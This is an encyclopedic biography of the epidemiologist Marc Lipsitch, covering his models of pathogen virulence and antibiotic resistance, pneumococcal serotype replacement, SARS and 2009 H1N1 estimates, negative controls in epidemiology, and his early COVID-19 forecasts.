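# Marc Lipsitch: A Career in Infectious Disease Epidemiology and Biosecurity

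## Training at Yale, Oxford and Emory: how pathogens evolve

Marc Lipsitch (born 1969) is an American epidemiologist who uses mathematics, statistics and genetics to study how infections spread and evolve. He spent 26 years at Harvard and moved to Stanford University in January 2026. Other epidemiologists know him mainly for his work on pneumococcal bacteria and their vaccines, and for models of SARS, influenza and COVID-19, while the wider public knows him as a critic of laboratory experiments that could start a pandemic. According to Stanford Medicine, his group studies how medicine, public health measures and human immunity change populations of pathogens, and how those changes affect human health.

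Lipsitch's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) gives these degrees and posts:

- 1991: B.A. in philosophy, Yale University
- 1992–1995: Rhodes Scholar at the University of Oxford; D.Phil. in zoology, 1995
- 1995–1999: postdoctoral researcher with Bruce Levin, Emory University
- 1997–1999: visiting scientist, US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC)
- 1999–2025: Harvard School of Public Health, as assistant professor, associate professor (from 2004) and professor (from 2006)
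- 2009–2025: director of Harvard's Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics (CCDD), which he founded
- 2021–2025: the CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics (CFA), as director for science until 2022 and then as senior advisor
- Since January 2026: professor at Stanford, with the Berberian Chair and a senior fellowship at the Center for International Security and Cooperation, and appointments in infectious diseases and in biology

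Lipsitch's degree was in zoology, but his thesis, *Pathogen transmission and the evolution of virulence*, was theoretical biology. His advisers were Martin Nowak, a mathematical biologist, and Robert May, an Australian physicist who had turned to ecology and epidemics. In a 2022 interview with The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions*, Lipsitch still named May as his role model. He said he admired May's frankness but tried not to copy his brusqueness.

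### Why harm the host?

A transmission model is a set of equations, or a simulation, that tracks how an infection spreads through a population. The simplest kind sorts people into compartments, such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and specifies how fast they move from one to another. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects. An epidemic grows when R is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1.

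In his doctoral research, Lipsitch studied why pathogens harm the hosts they depend on. Dead hosts rarely infect anyone, so one might expect every pathogen to become mild eventually, and many people do. Lipsitch told The Harvard Crimson that the leader of a country phoned him during the COVID-19 pandemic after hearing that the virus was like a toner cartridge and would eventually run out of ink. Lipsitch explained that viruses, unlike toner cartridges, replicate.

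May and the epidemiologist Roy Anderson had worked out the standard answer in the early 1980s. Suppose an infected person infects others at a rate b. The infectious period ends when that person dies of some unrelated cause (at rate m), dies of the infection (at rate a, the virulence) or recovers (at rate g). These rates add up, so the infectious period lasts 1/(m + a + g) on average, and

R = b(a) / (m + a + g)

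The notation b(a) means that transmission may depend on virulence. If it does not, b is a constant, extra virulence only shortens the infectious period, and the mildest strain outcompetes the others. But a pathogen that multiplies faster inside its host may be both easier to catch and more damaging, in which case b rises with a.

In an example with invented numbers, b is 3 times the square root of a, and m + g is 0.25. R is then about 2.1 for a mild strain (a = 0.04), 3.0 for an intermediate one (a = 0.25) and 2.4 for a deadly one (a = 1). The intermediate strain spreads best and displaces the other two.

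Lipsitch's own papers dealt with the many parasites that pass from parent to offspring (vertical transmission) as well as between unrelated hosts (horizontal transmission). Biologists widely believed that vertical transmission favors milder parasites, since a parasite that spreads through its host's offspring does badly if the host is too sick to reproduce.

The review *The adaptive evolution of virulence* credits Lipsitch and colleagues with predicting, in 1995, that parasites living by vertical transmission alone should be exceedingly rare. In their theory, the vertical part of R is the product of two fractions: the number of infected offspring that an infected host bears per year, as a share of a healthy host's births, and the infected host's lifespan, as a share of a healthy one's. Neither fraction can exceed 1, so their product cannot either, and a parasite that does any harm needs some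 horizontal transmission to make up the difference. A vertically transmitted parasite can still persist, however, if it protects its host against a worse one. Biologists still use the 1995 equations. *The effects of spatial structure on a host-parasite model* (2026) starts from them and notes that in this model the parasite never drives its host extinct.

A year later, Lipsitch, Nowak and Siller published a more surprising result in *The Evolution of Virulence in Pathogens with Vertical and Horizontal Transmission* (1996). They found that more opportunities for horizontal transmission could select for less virulence, whereas the biologist Paul Ewald had argued in 1987 that more horizontal transmission should mean more virulence. When hosts meet more often, more of them become infected, and few uninfected hosts are left. Transmission from parent to offspring then matters more than transmission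 by contact, which favors strains that leave their hosts alive and fertile. The strain with the highest R, which wins in the worked example above, can lose to a strain with a lower R, because R measures spread in an uninfected population and nearly all of these hosts are already infected.

Dhane, Soeharjono and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the model from scratch in *[Re] The Evolution of Virulence in Pathogens with Vertical and Horizontal Transmission*. They released 100 random strains, one every 1,000 time steps, and compared a contact rate of 0.5 with one of 4.0. Virulence was again lower at the higher rate. Their values of R were generally below the original ones, perhaps because they used a tenth as many strains and had to guess some settings that the 1996 paper left out. They also reran a version in which only virulent strains could infect many offspring, and higher virulence evolved. The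 replication confirms that the conclusion follows from the equations, but it cannot show whether the equations describe any real parasite.

That gap bothered Lipsitch too. The models "could sort of predict anything," he told The Harvard Crimson, and data did little to constrain them. The formula for R illustrates the problem. If b is constant, the virulence that maximizes R is zero. If b equals 3 times the square root of a, it is 0.25. If b equals 3a, R keeps rising as a rises, and the deadliest strain always wins. The prediction depends on how b changes with a, which is very hard to measure. Lipsitch said that in his early days, modeling had seemed to him a little like philosophy, abstract thought about the world that nobody could quite test. He began looking for problems where he could check his answers.

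### Bacteria and antibiotics at Emory

From 1995, Lipsitch studied bacteria with Bruce Levin, a population biologist at Emory University in Atlanta. Antibiotic resistance suited him because it let him study evolution as it happened, constrained his models, and was also a serious public health problem.

In *The population dynamics of antimicrobial chemotherapy* (1997), Lipsitch and Levin modeled drug-sensitive and drug-resistant populations of bacteria in a single patient under treatment. They asked how likely a resistant mutant is to appear during treatment, when drug combinations or large, infrequent doses prevent resistance, and when missed doses cause treatment to fail.

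A rough illustration shows why combining drugs helps. If one cell division in 100 million produces a mutant resistant to a given drug, an infection of a billion bacteria has probably produced several before the first pill. A mutant resistant to two unrelated drugs at once would arise in one division in 10 million billion. Missed doses undo some of this protection because surviving bacteria start dividing again, and each division is another chance to mutate.

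The question of dose is still open. Doctors have long favored treating infections with high doses, but Day and Read, in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?* (2016), point to recent experiments that challenge the practice. A high dose leaves fewer sensitive bacteria to mutate, but it also removes the competitors of any resistant cells already present.

Mutation during treatment matters most for infections like tuberculosis. In many other bacteria, resistance depends on genes picked up from other strains, and it seldom arises in the patient who takes the drug. The important process in these bacteria is competition between strains across a whole population. The Oxford pediatrician Richard Moxon introduced Lipsitch to a problem of this kind that concerned vaccines. Lipsitch pursued it at Emory and, from 1997 to 1999, as a visiting scientist in the CDC's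 Respiratory Diseases Immunology Section.

### The serotype model

*Streptococcus pneumoniae*, the pneumococcus, lives in the nose and throat. Carriers, most of whom never fall ill, do nearly all the spreading. In the United States in the 1990s, the bacterium caused an estimated 500,000 cases of pneumonia, 3,000 cases of meningitis and 7 million ear infections a year. It had 90 known serotypes, which differ in the sugar capsule around the cell. The new conjugate vaccines targeted only a handful of these serotypes, and they protected against carriage as well as disease. Some researchers therefore worried that the vaccines would open a niche for the serotypes they left out.

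Lipsitch published his model of the problem in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1997 and explained it for medical readers in *Bacterial Vaccines and Serotype Replacement* (1999). In the model, a person can carry serotype 1, serotype 2, both or neither. People acquire each type at a rate proportional to the number who already carry it. For someone who already carries one type, the rate of acquiring the other is multiplied by a factor c. If c is 1, carrying one type has no effect on acquiring the other, and if c is 0, it prevents it entirely. A fraction f of newborns receive a vaccine that blocks type 1 completely and, in some versions of the model, partially protects against type 2.

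In a simple example, not one of Lipsitch's, suppose R is 3 for type 1 and 2 for type 2, and c is 0. Before vaccination, two-thirds of people carry type 1. Only the remaining third can catch type 2, and since 2 × 1/3 is less than 1, type 2 cannot spread. If half of all newborns are then vaccinated, by the time the population has turned over, type 1 has died out and half of all people carry type 2, which was absent before.

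This is serotype replacement. Lipsitch drew several predictions from the general model:

- If serotypes compete, a vaccine against one will raise the prevalence of the other, most of all when coverage is high and competition is strong.
- A serotype that is in the vaccine can increase too, if the vaccine works poorly against it and well against its rivals.
- With only two serotypes, the gain cannot exceed the loss. If 15% of people carry type 1 and 20% carry type 2, type 2 can reach 35% at most. With three or more serotypes this limit can fail.
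- Replacement has a benefit, since the incoming strains help to keep the vaccine strains out.

The limit on gains could also explain why there was no sign of replacement in rich countries after vaccination against another bacterium, *Haemophilus influenzae* type b (Hib), cut invasive disease by 90% or more. Lipsitch argued that so few children there had carried Hib before vaccination that removing it freed almost no space. He acknowledged that the biology of the two species might also differ.

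In early trials of pneumococcal vaccines, by contrast, vaccinated children carried serotypes outside the vaccine more often than controls did. The rates were 79% against 42.5% in Gambia and 39% against 21% in South Africa. Part of such a gap could be an artifact that Lipsitch called unmasking. Laboratories usually typed only one or a few colonies per swab, so in an unvaccinated child an abundant strain targeted by the vaccine could hide a rarer one outside it. Lipsitch devised a statistical test for whether unmasking alone could explain the results. In the South African data it could not (p = 0.02). The small Gambian dataset showed a similar pattern, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.085).

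The Gambian results showing replacement in carriage appeared in 1996, a year before the model, so the model deserves less credit for predicting it than one might think. Lipsitch also assumed that serotypes compete, and conceded that the best evidence for this might be the replacement seen in the trials. He left out acquired immunity and warned that including it might change the results.

His riskier claim was that a trial's promising results on disease might be misleading. The trial, which tested the seven-serotype vaccine in 37,000 Californian infants and children, had found no increase in invasive disease from other serotypes. (Disease is invasive when the bacteria reach the blood, the fluid around the brain or another normally sterile site.) But only a small part of the community had received the vaccine, and Lipsitch thought replacement should grow once all children did.

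### What happened after 2000

The United States began giving infants the seven-serotype vaccine, PCV7, in 2000, and other countries followed. *Serotype-Specific Changes in Invasive Pneumococcal Disease after Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccine Introduction* (Feikin, Kagucia and colleagues, 2013) pooled surveillance data from 21 sites and compared the disease doctors saw at each site with an estimate of what would have occurred without the vaccine. Seven years after the vaccine's introduction, invasive disease in children under five was at 3% of the expected rate for the vaccine serotypes and 281% for all others. Lipsitch had therefore been right not to rely on the Californian trial.

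And yet total disease in these children was down by half, to 49% of the expected rate. (Only five sites had data for the seventh year, but the fifth-year figures, from six sites, are close.) A near-tripling sounds like a disaster until one asks what it was a tripling of. The rates that Miller, Andrews and colleagues (2011) reported in *Herd immunity and serotype replacement 4 years after seven-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccination* make this plain. They cover England and Wales, in cases of invasive disease per 100,000 people a year:

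| | Under 2, 2000–06 | Under 2, 2009–10 | 65 and over, 2000–06 | 65 and over, 2009–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine serotypes | 40.8 | 0.9 | 18.2 | 3.4 |
| Other serotypes | 13.4 | 22.7 | 16.6 | 24.8 |
| All | 54.2 | 23.6 | 34.8 | 28.2 |

Among the youngest children, the other serotypes had caused only a quarter of the disease, so a 68% rise still left the total down by 56%. Among older people, who benefited only because children stopped infecting them, the other serotypes had caused nearly half. A smaller rise of 48% therefore offset more than half of the gain, and the total fell by 19%. These figures are corrected for better reporting over the decade. Across all ages, disease fell by 34% with the correction, but by 12% in a cruder comparison that omits it and uses only 2004–06 as the baseline.

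Older Americans did better, with a lasting drop of around 40%. But replacement canceled most of the benefit in Spain, the Netherlands and France, and in some indigenous populations of the United States and Australia. Lipsitch had said that the extent of replacement would vary from place to place with vaccine coverage and with how common the vaccine types had been, but nobody had forecast the amounts. In *7-Valent Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccination in England and Wales*, Choi, Jit and colleagues (2011) had to refit an earlier British model that had assumed an outcome like the American one, because replacement was happening faster than it had in the United States.

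Weinberger, Malley and Lipsitch (2011) concluded in *Serotype replacement in disease after pneumococcal vaccination* that other serotypes had replaced the vaccine serotypes in carriage almost completely, so about as many people carried pneumococci as before. In most places disease rebounded less than carriage, most likely because the new strains were generally less likely to invade the body. The 1997 model could not have shown this because it described only carriage. Lipsitch had pointed out in 1999 that the effect on disease would depend on how dangerous each serotype was.

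Vaccines against ten and thirteen serotypes, PCV10 and PCV13, replaced PCV7 from about 2010, and the same pattern followed. Bennett, Deloria Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Global impact of ten-valent and 13-valent pneumococcal conjugate vaccines*, analyzed 47 sites in 30 countries. Six years after the switch, serotypes outside PCV13 caused 2.3 to 3.3 times as much disease in children under five as before any conjugate vaccine, but total disease in that age group was down by 58% to 74%.

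Serotype 19A, which spread after the introduction of PCV7, a vaccine that did not include it, offers something close to a natural experiment because PCV13 includes it but PCV10 does not. In young children, 19A disease fell 61% to 79% below its level before any vaccine at sites using PCV13, but rose to between 1.6 and 2.3 times that level at sites using PCV10. Manufacturers have kept adding serotypes since. Miller and colleagues named 22F in 2011 as one of the main replacing strains in England and Wales, and it was added to a childhood vaccine, the fifteen-serotype PCV15, in 2022.

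## Harvard from 1999 to 2019: SARS, influenza and a new research center

At Harvard, Lipsitch continued to study pneumococci, now through experiments as well as theory. According to the Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics' *Faculty* page, he directed a microbiology laboratory devoted to them for 15 years. But much of the work he became known for in these years concerned epidemics already under way, when governments wanted answers within weeks and the data were poor.

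### SARS and the two-thirds threshold

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), caused by a new coronavirus, appeared in China in November 2002. By May 2003, 31 countries had reported probable cases. There was no vaccine, so health officials relied on isolating the sick and quarantining their contacts, and they did not know whether this would be enough.

In *Transmission Dynamics and Control of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* (2003), Lipsitch, Cohen and colleagues estimated the reproductive number (R) of SARS. The team included the tuberculosis researcher Megan Murray, the statistician James Robins and officials from Singapore's health ministry. *Science* received the paper on May 8 and published it online 15 days later.

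R can be measured by counting how many people each patient infects, and Singapore had such records for its first 205 probable cases. Patients who fell ill in the first week of the outbreak infected seven others on average, and those who fell ill in the second week infected 1.6. In most later weeks the average was below 1. Because Singapore acted so quickly, too few cases predated its control measures to give a reliable estimate of how SARS spreads without them.

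The team therefore worked backward from the speed of the epidemic. This requires the serial interval, the time from one patient's first symptoms to the first symptoms of someone whom that patient infected. If cases triple every 8 days and the serial interval is 8 days, each patient must be infecting about three others. If the serial interval is 16 days, the same growth requires about nine. The team used a more careful version of this reasoning:

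R = 1 + λv + f(1 − f)(λv)²

Here v is the serial interval, f is the fraction of it that passes before the infected person becomes infectious, and λ is the growth rate, calculated as the natural logarithm of the number of cases so far, divided by the number of days since the first case.

Hong Kong had reported 425 cases by March 28, 41 days after its first and just before it took specific measures against SARS. The growth rate, λ, was therefore about 0.148 per day, and cases were doubling every 4.7 days. Using Singapore's mean serial interval of 8.4 days and an f of 0.7, R comes to about 2.6. Because the serial interval had been 10 days in the first two weeks of Singapore's outbreak, before full-scale control measures, the team tried values from 8 to 12 days. These gave an R of 2.2 to 3.6, which the team summarized as "about three."

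The formula uses the logarithm of the case count, so missing cases had little effect on λ. Nearly doubling the worldwide total, from 7,919 to 15,000, raises λ by only 7%.

Superspreading was a bigger problem, because when a few people cause most of the spread, an early epidemic can grow quickly or slowly by chance. Five people had infected 103 of Singapore's first 201 probable cases. Simulations that allowed for superspreading gave R a 90% chance of lying between 1.5 and 7.7, given the model and the data (a 90% credible interval).

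Superspreading also means that most imported cases do not start a large outbreak. If R is 2 and patients differ only by chance in how many people they infect, one imported case starts a large outbreak about 80% of the time. In the most uneven distribution the team considered, the calculated chance is about 11%. Even then, 20 imported cases would start an outbreak about 90% of the time, so a city that had avoided one after its first case or two was still at risk from later cases.

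If control measures prevent a fraction c of infections, each patient infects R(1 − c) others. The epidemic shrinks once this number is below 1, so c must be greater than 1 − 1/R. If R is 3, for example, the measures must prevent more than two-thirds of transmissions.

Officials could combine isolation and quarantine to control the epidemic. If they quarantine a third of infected contacts before they can infect anyone, and isolate patients fast enough to halve the infectious period, R falls from 3 to 3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1. Any further reduction makes the epidemic shrink. The model also suggested that, beyond a certain point, quarantining a larger share of contacts reduces the total number of days people spend in quarantine, because the epidemic ends sooner.

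These calculations assumed that quarantine worked perfectly for everyone it reached. The share of transmissions that had to be prevented also varied across the wide interval for R, from a third at an R of 1.5 to 87% at 7.7. Lipsitch and colleagues nevertheless concluded that an achievable combination of measures could contain SARS.

The outbreak was declared contained on July 5, 2003, with a final toll of 8,098 cases and 774 deaths, according to Poutanen and McGeer (2004) in *Transmission and control of SARS*. Singapore and Vietnam already had SARS under control when the *Science* paper appeared, so their success was evidence for its argument. The test was whether Taiwan, mainland China and Hong Kong could also control it. Their success does not show that R was 3, however, since strong enough measures would have worked at other values as well.

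The review *Epidemiology, transmission dynamics and control of SARS* (2004) attributes the control of SARS to the timing of infectiousness as well as a low R. Infectiousness peaked after symptoms began, so officials could find most patients before they had done most of their infecting. The 2003 paper had warned that control would be much harder if people without symptoms spread the virus.

### How deadly was the 2009 flu?

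When a new H1N1 influenza virus appeared in the spring of 2009, the urgent question was how many of the infected would die, whereas with SARS it had been how fast the disease spread. Some governments had based their pandemic plans partly on the case-fatality ratio, the share of cases that end in death. Nobody could estimate that ratio, so those governments had to change their plans within weeks.

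The difficulty was counting cases, since most people with flu never take a laboratory test. By July 23, American states had reported 43,677 laboratory-confirmed cases and 302 deaths. Dividing deaths by confirmed cases alone gives a fatality rate of 0.7%. At that rate, the virus would have killed about 700,000 Americans if a third of the population had fallen ill.

Reed, Angulo and colleagues (2009), in *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009*, a paper from the CDC on which Lipsitch was a coauthor, estimated how many cases went missing at each step between illness and official count. For patients who stayed out of the hospital, the ranges after May 12 were:

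- 42% to 58% of sick people saw a doctor
- the doctor took a specimen from 19% to 34% of these
- 5% to 15% of specimens went on for confirmatory testing
- the test detected 90% to 100% of infections
- 95% to 100% of confirmed cases reached the CDC

Multiplying the midpoints gives about 1.2%, or one reported case for about every 80 real ones. The full calculation, which drew values at random from the ranges 10,000 times, gave an estimate of 3.0 million people with symptoms, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 5.7 million.

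Deaths go uncounted too, though less often. *The Severity of Pandemic H1N1 Influenza in the United States* (Presanis, De Angelis and colleagues, 2009), with Lipsitch as senior author, dealt with both problems. No American city had good data on everything from mild illness to death, but Milwaukee had tested many mild cases early on, and New York had kept careful track of hospital patients and deaths. The team combined the two cities' data in what it called a pyramid, in which each level is a fraction of the one below. About half of people with symptoms saw a doctor, 2.9% of those went to the hospital, and 2.7% of hospital patients died. Multiplying these fractions and adding deaths outside hospitals gives roughly 0.05%. The full model estimated that 0.048% of people with symptoms died, or about one in 2,000, with a 95% credible interval of 0.026% to 0.096%.

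The team also estimated the fatality ratio without data from Milwaukee. They used a telephone survey of about 2,000 New York households, which recorded who had recently had a flu-like illness. Counting all of these illnesses as H1N1 gave a fatality ratio of 0.007%, or about one in 14,000.

The two estimates differed sevenfold, and there was good reason to think the lower one was too low. About 12% of New Yorkers in the 2009 survey reported a flu-like illness, but 20.8% had reported one in a similar survey in the fall of 2003, before flu had begun to circulate much. People evidently report plenty of flu-like illness even when there is little flu, and counting it all as H1N1 makes the virus look milder than it is. The higher estimate also had weaknesses, including assumptions about how many hospital cases the tests had missed. Presanis and colleagues concluded that the true figure probably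 lay between the two. Even the higher estimate was about a fourteenth of the crude 0.7%.

Lipsitch was meanwhile advising the government as a member of the H1N1 working group of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) and of Team B, which advised the CDC. PCAST sent its report, *U.S. Preparations For 2009-H1N1 Influenza* (2009), to President Obama on August 7. According to the White House's *Diligence on H1N1* (2009), the council thought the pandemic was unlikely to resemble that of 1918–19.

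The public mostly noticed the council's "plausible scenario". As CIDRAP News reported in *CDC offers perspective on White House flu severity scenario* (2009), 30% to 50% of Americans caught the virus in this scenario, 1.8 million went to the hospital and 30,000 to 90,000 died. Health officials estimated that ordinary seasonal flu caused about 36,000 deaths a year.

The severity paper allows a rough check on that scenario. If 40% of the population caught the virus and half of them had symptoms, the pyramid method implies 15,000 to 58,000 deaths and the telephone method 3,000 to 5,400. The council's range overlaps with the first estimate and lies far above the second. By the time the paper came out in December, far fewer people appeared to be falling ill than the scenario had assumed, both in the Southern Hemisphere's winter and in the American autumn.

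Comparing H1N1 with seasonal flu by total deaths also ignores the ages of those who died. Seasonal flu kills mainly people over 65, whereas H1N1 affected younger people more severely than flu usually does. Among people with symptoms, adults under 65 were about 15 times as likely to die as school-age children, according to the pyramid method. For every patient who died, four to five needed intensive care or a ventilator, so the same virus could have been much deadlier in countries without enough intensive care beds.

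### Negative controls

In 2010 Lipsitch published an article about confounding in the journal *Epidemiology* with the statistician Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen, a coauthor of the SARS paper. Confounding is a false or distorted link between a treatment and an outcome that arises because a third factor affects both.

For example, in many studies of flu vaccination, vaccinated people over 65 were much less likely than unvaccinated ones to be hospitalized or die during the winter. The vaccine might have protected them, but very frail people may also be less likely to get to a clinic for a shot, and they are more likely to die with or without one.

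Suppose that a vaccine has no effect, and that 10% of vaccinated people and 30% of unvaccinated people are frail. If 10% of frail people and 1% of robust people go to the hospital in a given month, then 1.9% of vaccinated people and 3.7% of unvaccinated people would go, and the vaccine would appear to prevent about half of hospitalizations.

Researchers usually adjust for confounders by comparing people of similar health, but they can adjust only for what they have measured, and medical records capture frailty poorly. Lipsitch and his coauthors proposed adding a comparison in which the treatment cannot have any effect, so that any apparent effect would show that something is wrong with the study.

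A flu vaccine cannot prevent flu deaths before the flu season starts, so any apparent benefit then points to other differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes how researchers compared vaccinated and unvaccinated older people before, during and after the season. The link between vaccination and fewer hospitalizations was virtually the same before the season as during it. The vaccinated people had been healthier to begin with, so the apparent benefit in winter was at least partly an illusion. The vaccine may still have worked, but this kind of study could not measure how well.

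Hospitalization before the season is a negative-control outcome because it replaces the outcome of interest. Researchers can also replace the treatment. To study whether smoking during pregnancy reduces birth weight, they can look at the father's smoking, which should matter much less than the mother's if the harm comes through her blood. If the two look equally harmful, the cause is more likely to be something else that smoking families have in common.

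Laboratory biologists routinely use negative controls, for instance by repeating an experiment with the key ingredient left out. Epidemiologists had occasionally used the idea under other names. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) credit Lipsitch and his coauthors with popularizing the term in epidemiology and still use the 2010 paper's two conditions. The control must have no causal link with the treatment or outcome under study, and it must be open to the same biases.

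The second condition causes most of the difficulty. Hospitalization for flu-like illness before flu season is a good control because frailty affects it in much the same way as it affects winter hospitalization. Sunburn, for example, would be a poor choice. Researchers cannot confirm that a control shares a confounder they have not measured, so they have to use judgment when choosing one.

*Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* (2023) points out that the method can mislead whether or not the control shows an effect. A false effect in the control may come from measurement errors or from how people entered the study, so it does not necessarily mean that the main result is confounded. If the control shows no effect, two biases may have canceled each other out.

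A negative control also can't give the correct estimate on its own. Subtracting the false effect found in autumn from the effect found in winter gives the right answer only if frailty distorts both by the same amount, and it may not, since some of the frailest people die in between. Statisticians have since developed methods that correct the estimate, some of which pair a control outcome with a control exposure, but all of them need further assumptions. The simplest method that Bots and colleagues describe assumes that the treatment changes the outcome by the same amount in every individual, which is hard to believe of most medicines.

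Still, the check is worth doing because it takes little effort and sometimes catches a serious mistake. Lipsitch kept using it, most prominently in the Israeli study of a COVID-19 vaccine.

### The Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics

Lipsitch founded CCDD in 2009, the year of the flu pandemic, and its first annual symposium, in June 2010, was about that pandemic's lessons for surveillance. The center's early money came from the Models of Infectious Disease Agent Study (MIDAS), a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) program that funded epidemic modeling research. MIDAS supported CCDD as one of its centers of excellence until 2021. Private gifts have also helped fund the center, including a 2020 fund from the Morris-Singer Foundation.

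CCDD develops models and statistical methods, studies particular diseases and advises governments. Its members' work included forecasting. Lipsitch belonged to a team led by Jeffrey Shaman that won the CDC's Predict the Influenza Season Challenge in 2014. Shaman's method, adapted from weather forecasting, repeatedly corrected a running model of the epidemic as new data came in.

Lipsitch developed Harvard's course on mathematical models of infectious diseases and taught it alone 14 times between 2001 and 2025. The center also ran short courses with Imperial College London and the University of Hong Kong for people who had to use models in their jobs. It held these courses at the CDC in 2011 and 2014, and ran others with the University of Hong Kong in Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur.

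Several of the center's faculty worked closely with Lipsitch:

- **Megan Murray**, who studies tuberculosis, much of it in Peru, was a senior colleague on the SARS paper. She and Lipsitch had started Harvard's seminar in infectious disease epidemiology together in 2000.
- **William Hanage** studies how bacteria and viruses evolve in response to vaccines and drugs. He was the center's associate director under Lipsitch, and the two worked together on how resistance spreads among pneumococci.
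- **Caroline Buckee** works mainly on malaria and uses data from mobile phones and satellites to study how infections travel. She and Lipsitch jointly supervised several postdoctoral researchers.
- **Yonatan Grad**, an infectious disease physician, was a postdoctoral researcher with Lipsitch from 2010 to 2014. He uses bacterial genomes, among other tools, to study how antibiotic resistance emerges and spreads.

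Grad became director on January 1, 2026, when Lipsitch left for Stanford. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Faculty news* (2026), the associate director is Jeff Imai-Eaton, who models HIV epidemics. Lipsitch remains an adjunct professor at Harvard.

Other trainees run research groups elsewhere. Ben Cooper, now a professor at Oxford, came to Harvard as a postdoctoral researcher in 2002 and worked on the SARS paper and the 2009 severity paper. Daniel Weinberger, now at Yale, did his doctorate with Lipsitch and was first author on their 2011 review of serotype replacement. Gili Regev-Yochay, who heads an infectious disease epidemiology unit in Israel, taught a course on antibiotic resistance with Lipsitch from 2008. Joseph Lewnard, now at Berkeley, worked with him on how well pneumococcal vaccines prevent ear infections.

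### Honors

Harvard's public health school gave Lipsitch its mentoring award in 2006 and an award for mentoring junior faculty in 2012. In 2011 he received the Kenneth Rothman Award for the best paper published in *Epidemiology* in 2010, the year his article on negative controls appeared. In 2015 the American Academy of Microbiology elected him a fellow, an honor given for original contributions to the field.

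The National Academy of Medicine elected Lipsitch in October 2020. He was often in the news about COVID-19 by then, but he was elected for his earlier scientific work, according to a biography from the Center for Communicable Disease Dynamics. In 2021 he received a Special Award from the American College of Epidemiology and the Wade Hampton Frost Lectureship Award from the American Public Health Association. Frost was an epidemiologist who helped devise one of the classic mathematical models of epidemics. By December 2025, Lipsitch's CV listed 418 peer-reviewed articles, the earliest of which is a 1994 paper on polygamy in birds.

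## COVID-19: research, public debate and service at the CDC

Lipsitch first heard experts discussing the new coronavirus at a meeting in Washington in late January 2020. He told The Harvard Crimson that by mid-February he was saying publicly that it would be a large event.

### How many people would catch it?

In February 2020, Lipsitch told The Wall Street Journal that if there was a pandemic, the virus would probably infect 40% to 70% of the world's population within a year. Mediaite's *Harvard Professor Sounds Alarm on ‘Likely’ Coronavirus Pandemic* and other reports repeated the figures. On February 28, in the Deep Background podcast interview *The Coronavirus Isn't Going Away* (2020), he added two conditions that he said he should have stated. The forecast applied only to adults, because nobody knew how often children caught the virus, and it assumed no strong countermeasures. He also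 said there was a 10% or even 20% chance that something nobody had thought of would completely invalidate the forecast.

He based the range partly on influenza. In the two largest flu pandemics of the twentieth century, he said, between 30% and almost 40% of people fell ill, and more than that caught the virus. His other guide was the simplest kind of transmission model, in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In that model, the share of people who eventually catch the infection, z, satisfies

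z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

In a well-mixed population, an epidemic with an R of 2 eventually infects about 80% of people, and one with an R of 2.5 infects about 89%. With an R of 2, new infections start to decline once half the population is immune, but the people who are infectious at that point go on infecting others. Real populations are less well mixed, which usually lowers the total, so Lipsitch didn't put forward 80%.

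On March 4 he lowered the range to 20–60% of adults. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Coronavirus (COVID-19): Press Conference with Marc Lipsitch, 03/04/20* (2020), he explained that newer estimates of R were lower, mostly because researchers had changed their methods.

Antibody surveys later showed how many Americans had caught the virus. Bajema, Wiegand and colleagues (2020), in *Estimated SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence in the US as of September 2020*, found antibodies in fewer than 10% of people in 42 of 49 jurisdictions. Jones, Molina Manrique and colleagues (2023), in *Estimates of SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence and Incidence of Primary SARS-CoV-2 Infections*, tested blood donors aged 16 and over for antibodies produced by infection but not vaccination. Their estimates imply that 21% had caught the virus by the spring of 2021, 55% by early 2022 and 70% by the late summer of 2022.

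After a year, the United States was at the bottom of the revised range and far below the original one, which it took about two years to reach. The first-year figure is a poor test of the forecast because governments did take strong countermeasures. The later match doesn't vindicate the forecast either, since Lipsitch had been reasoning about the virus of early 2020 and much of the increase came from the Omicron variant. Clarke, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Seroprevalence of Infection-Induced SARS-CoV-2 Antibodies*, found that the share of Americans with antibodies from infection rose from 33.5% in December 2021 to 57.7% in February 2022.

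His claims about undetected cases were better supported. His group compared other countries with Singapore, which was unusually good at detecting infected travelers, and estimated that they had found only about a third as many as they would have with Singapore's detection rate. If the United States knew of a dozen imported cases, it had probably missed 20 to 25 more. On March 4, Lipsitch said there could already be hundreds of cases in the country. He was less successful at predicting where hidden outbreaks would occur. He had expected Indonesia to be among the first countries to have one, and was surprised by Italy and Iran.

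### Common colds as a guide to COVID-19

Nobody could yet know how SARS-CoV-2 would behave after its first wave. To project its spread, Kissler, Tedijanto and colleagues (2020) used data on two related coronaviruses, OC43 and HKU1, which cause common colds every winter. *Science* published their paper, *Projecting the transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 through the postpandemic period*, in April, with Lipsitch and Yonatan Grad as senior authors.

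Using five seasons of American data, the team tracked infections by multiplying the percentage of laboratory tests positive for each virus by the percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness. They estimated R for each week from the rise and fall of this figure, then separated the effect of the season from that of growing immunity. The season explained most of the rise in autumn, and immunity mattered more in the decline toward spring. In the best-fitting transmission model, R ranged from 1.7 in summer to 2.2 in winter, immunity lasted about 45 weeks, and each virus gave some protection against the other.

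They then added SARS-CoV-2 to the model as a third virus and varied what they didn't know:

- If immunity lasted about 40 weeks, there would be outbreaks every year.
- If it lasted two years, there would be outbreaks every other year.
- If it was permanent, the virus could disappear for five years or more after one major outbreak.
- If it lasted two years and colds gave mild protection as well, the virus could seem to die out and return in 2024.

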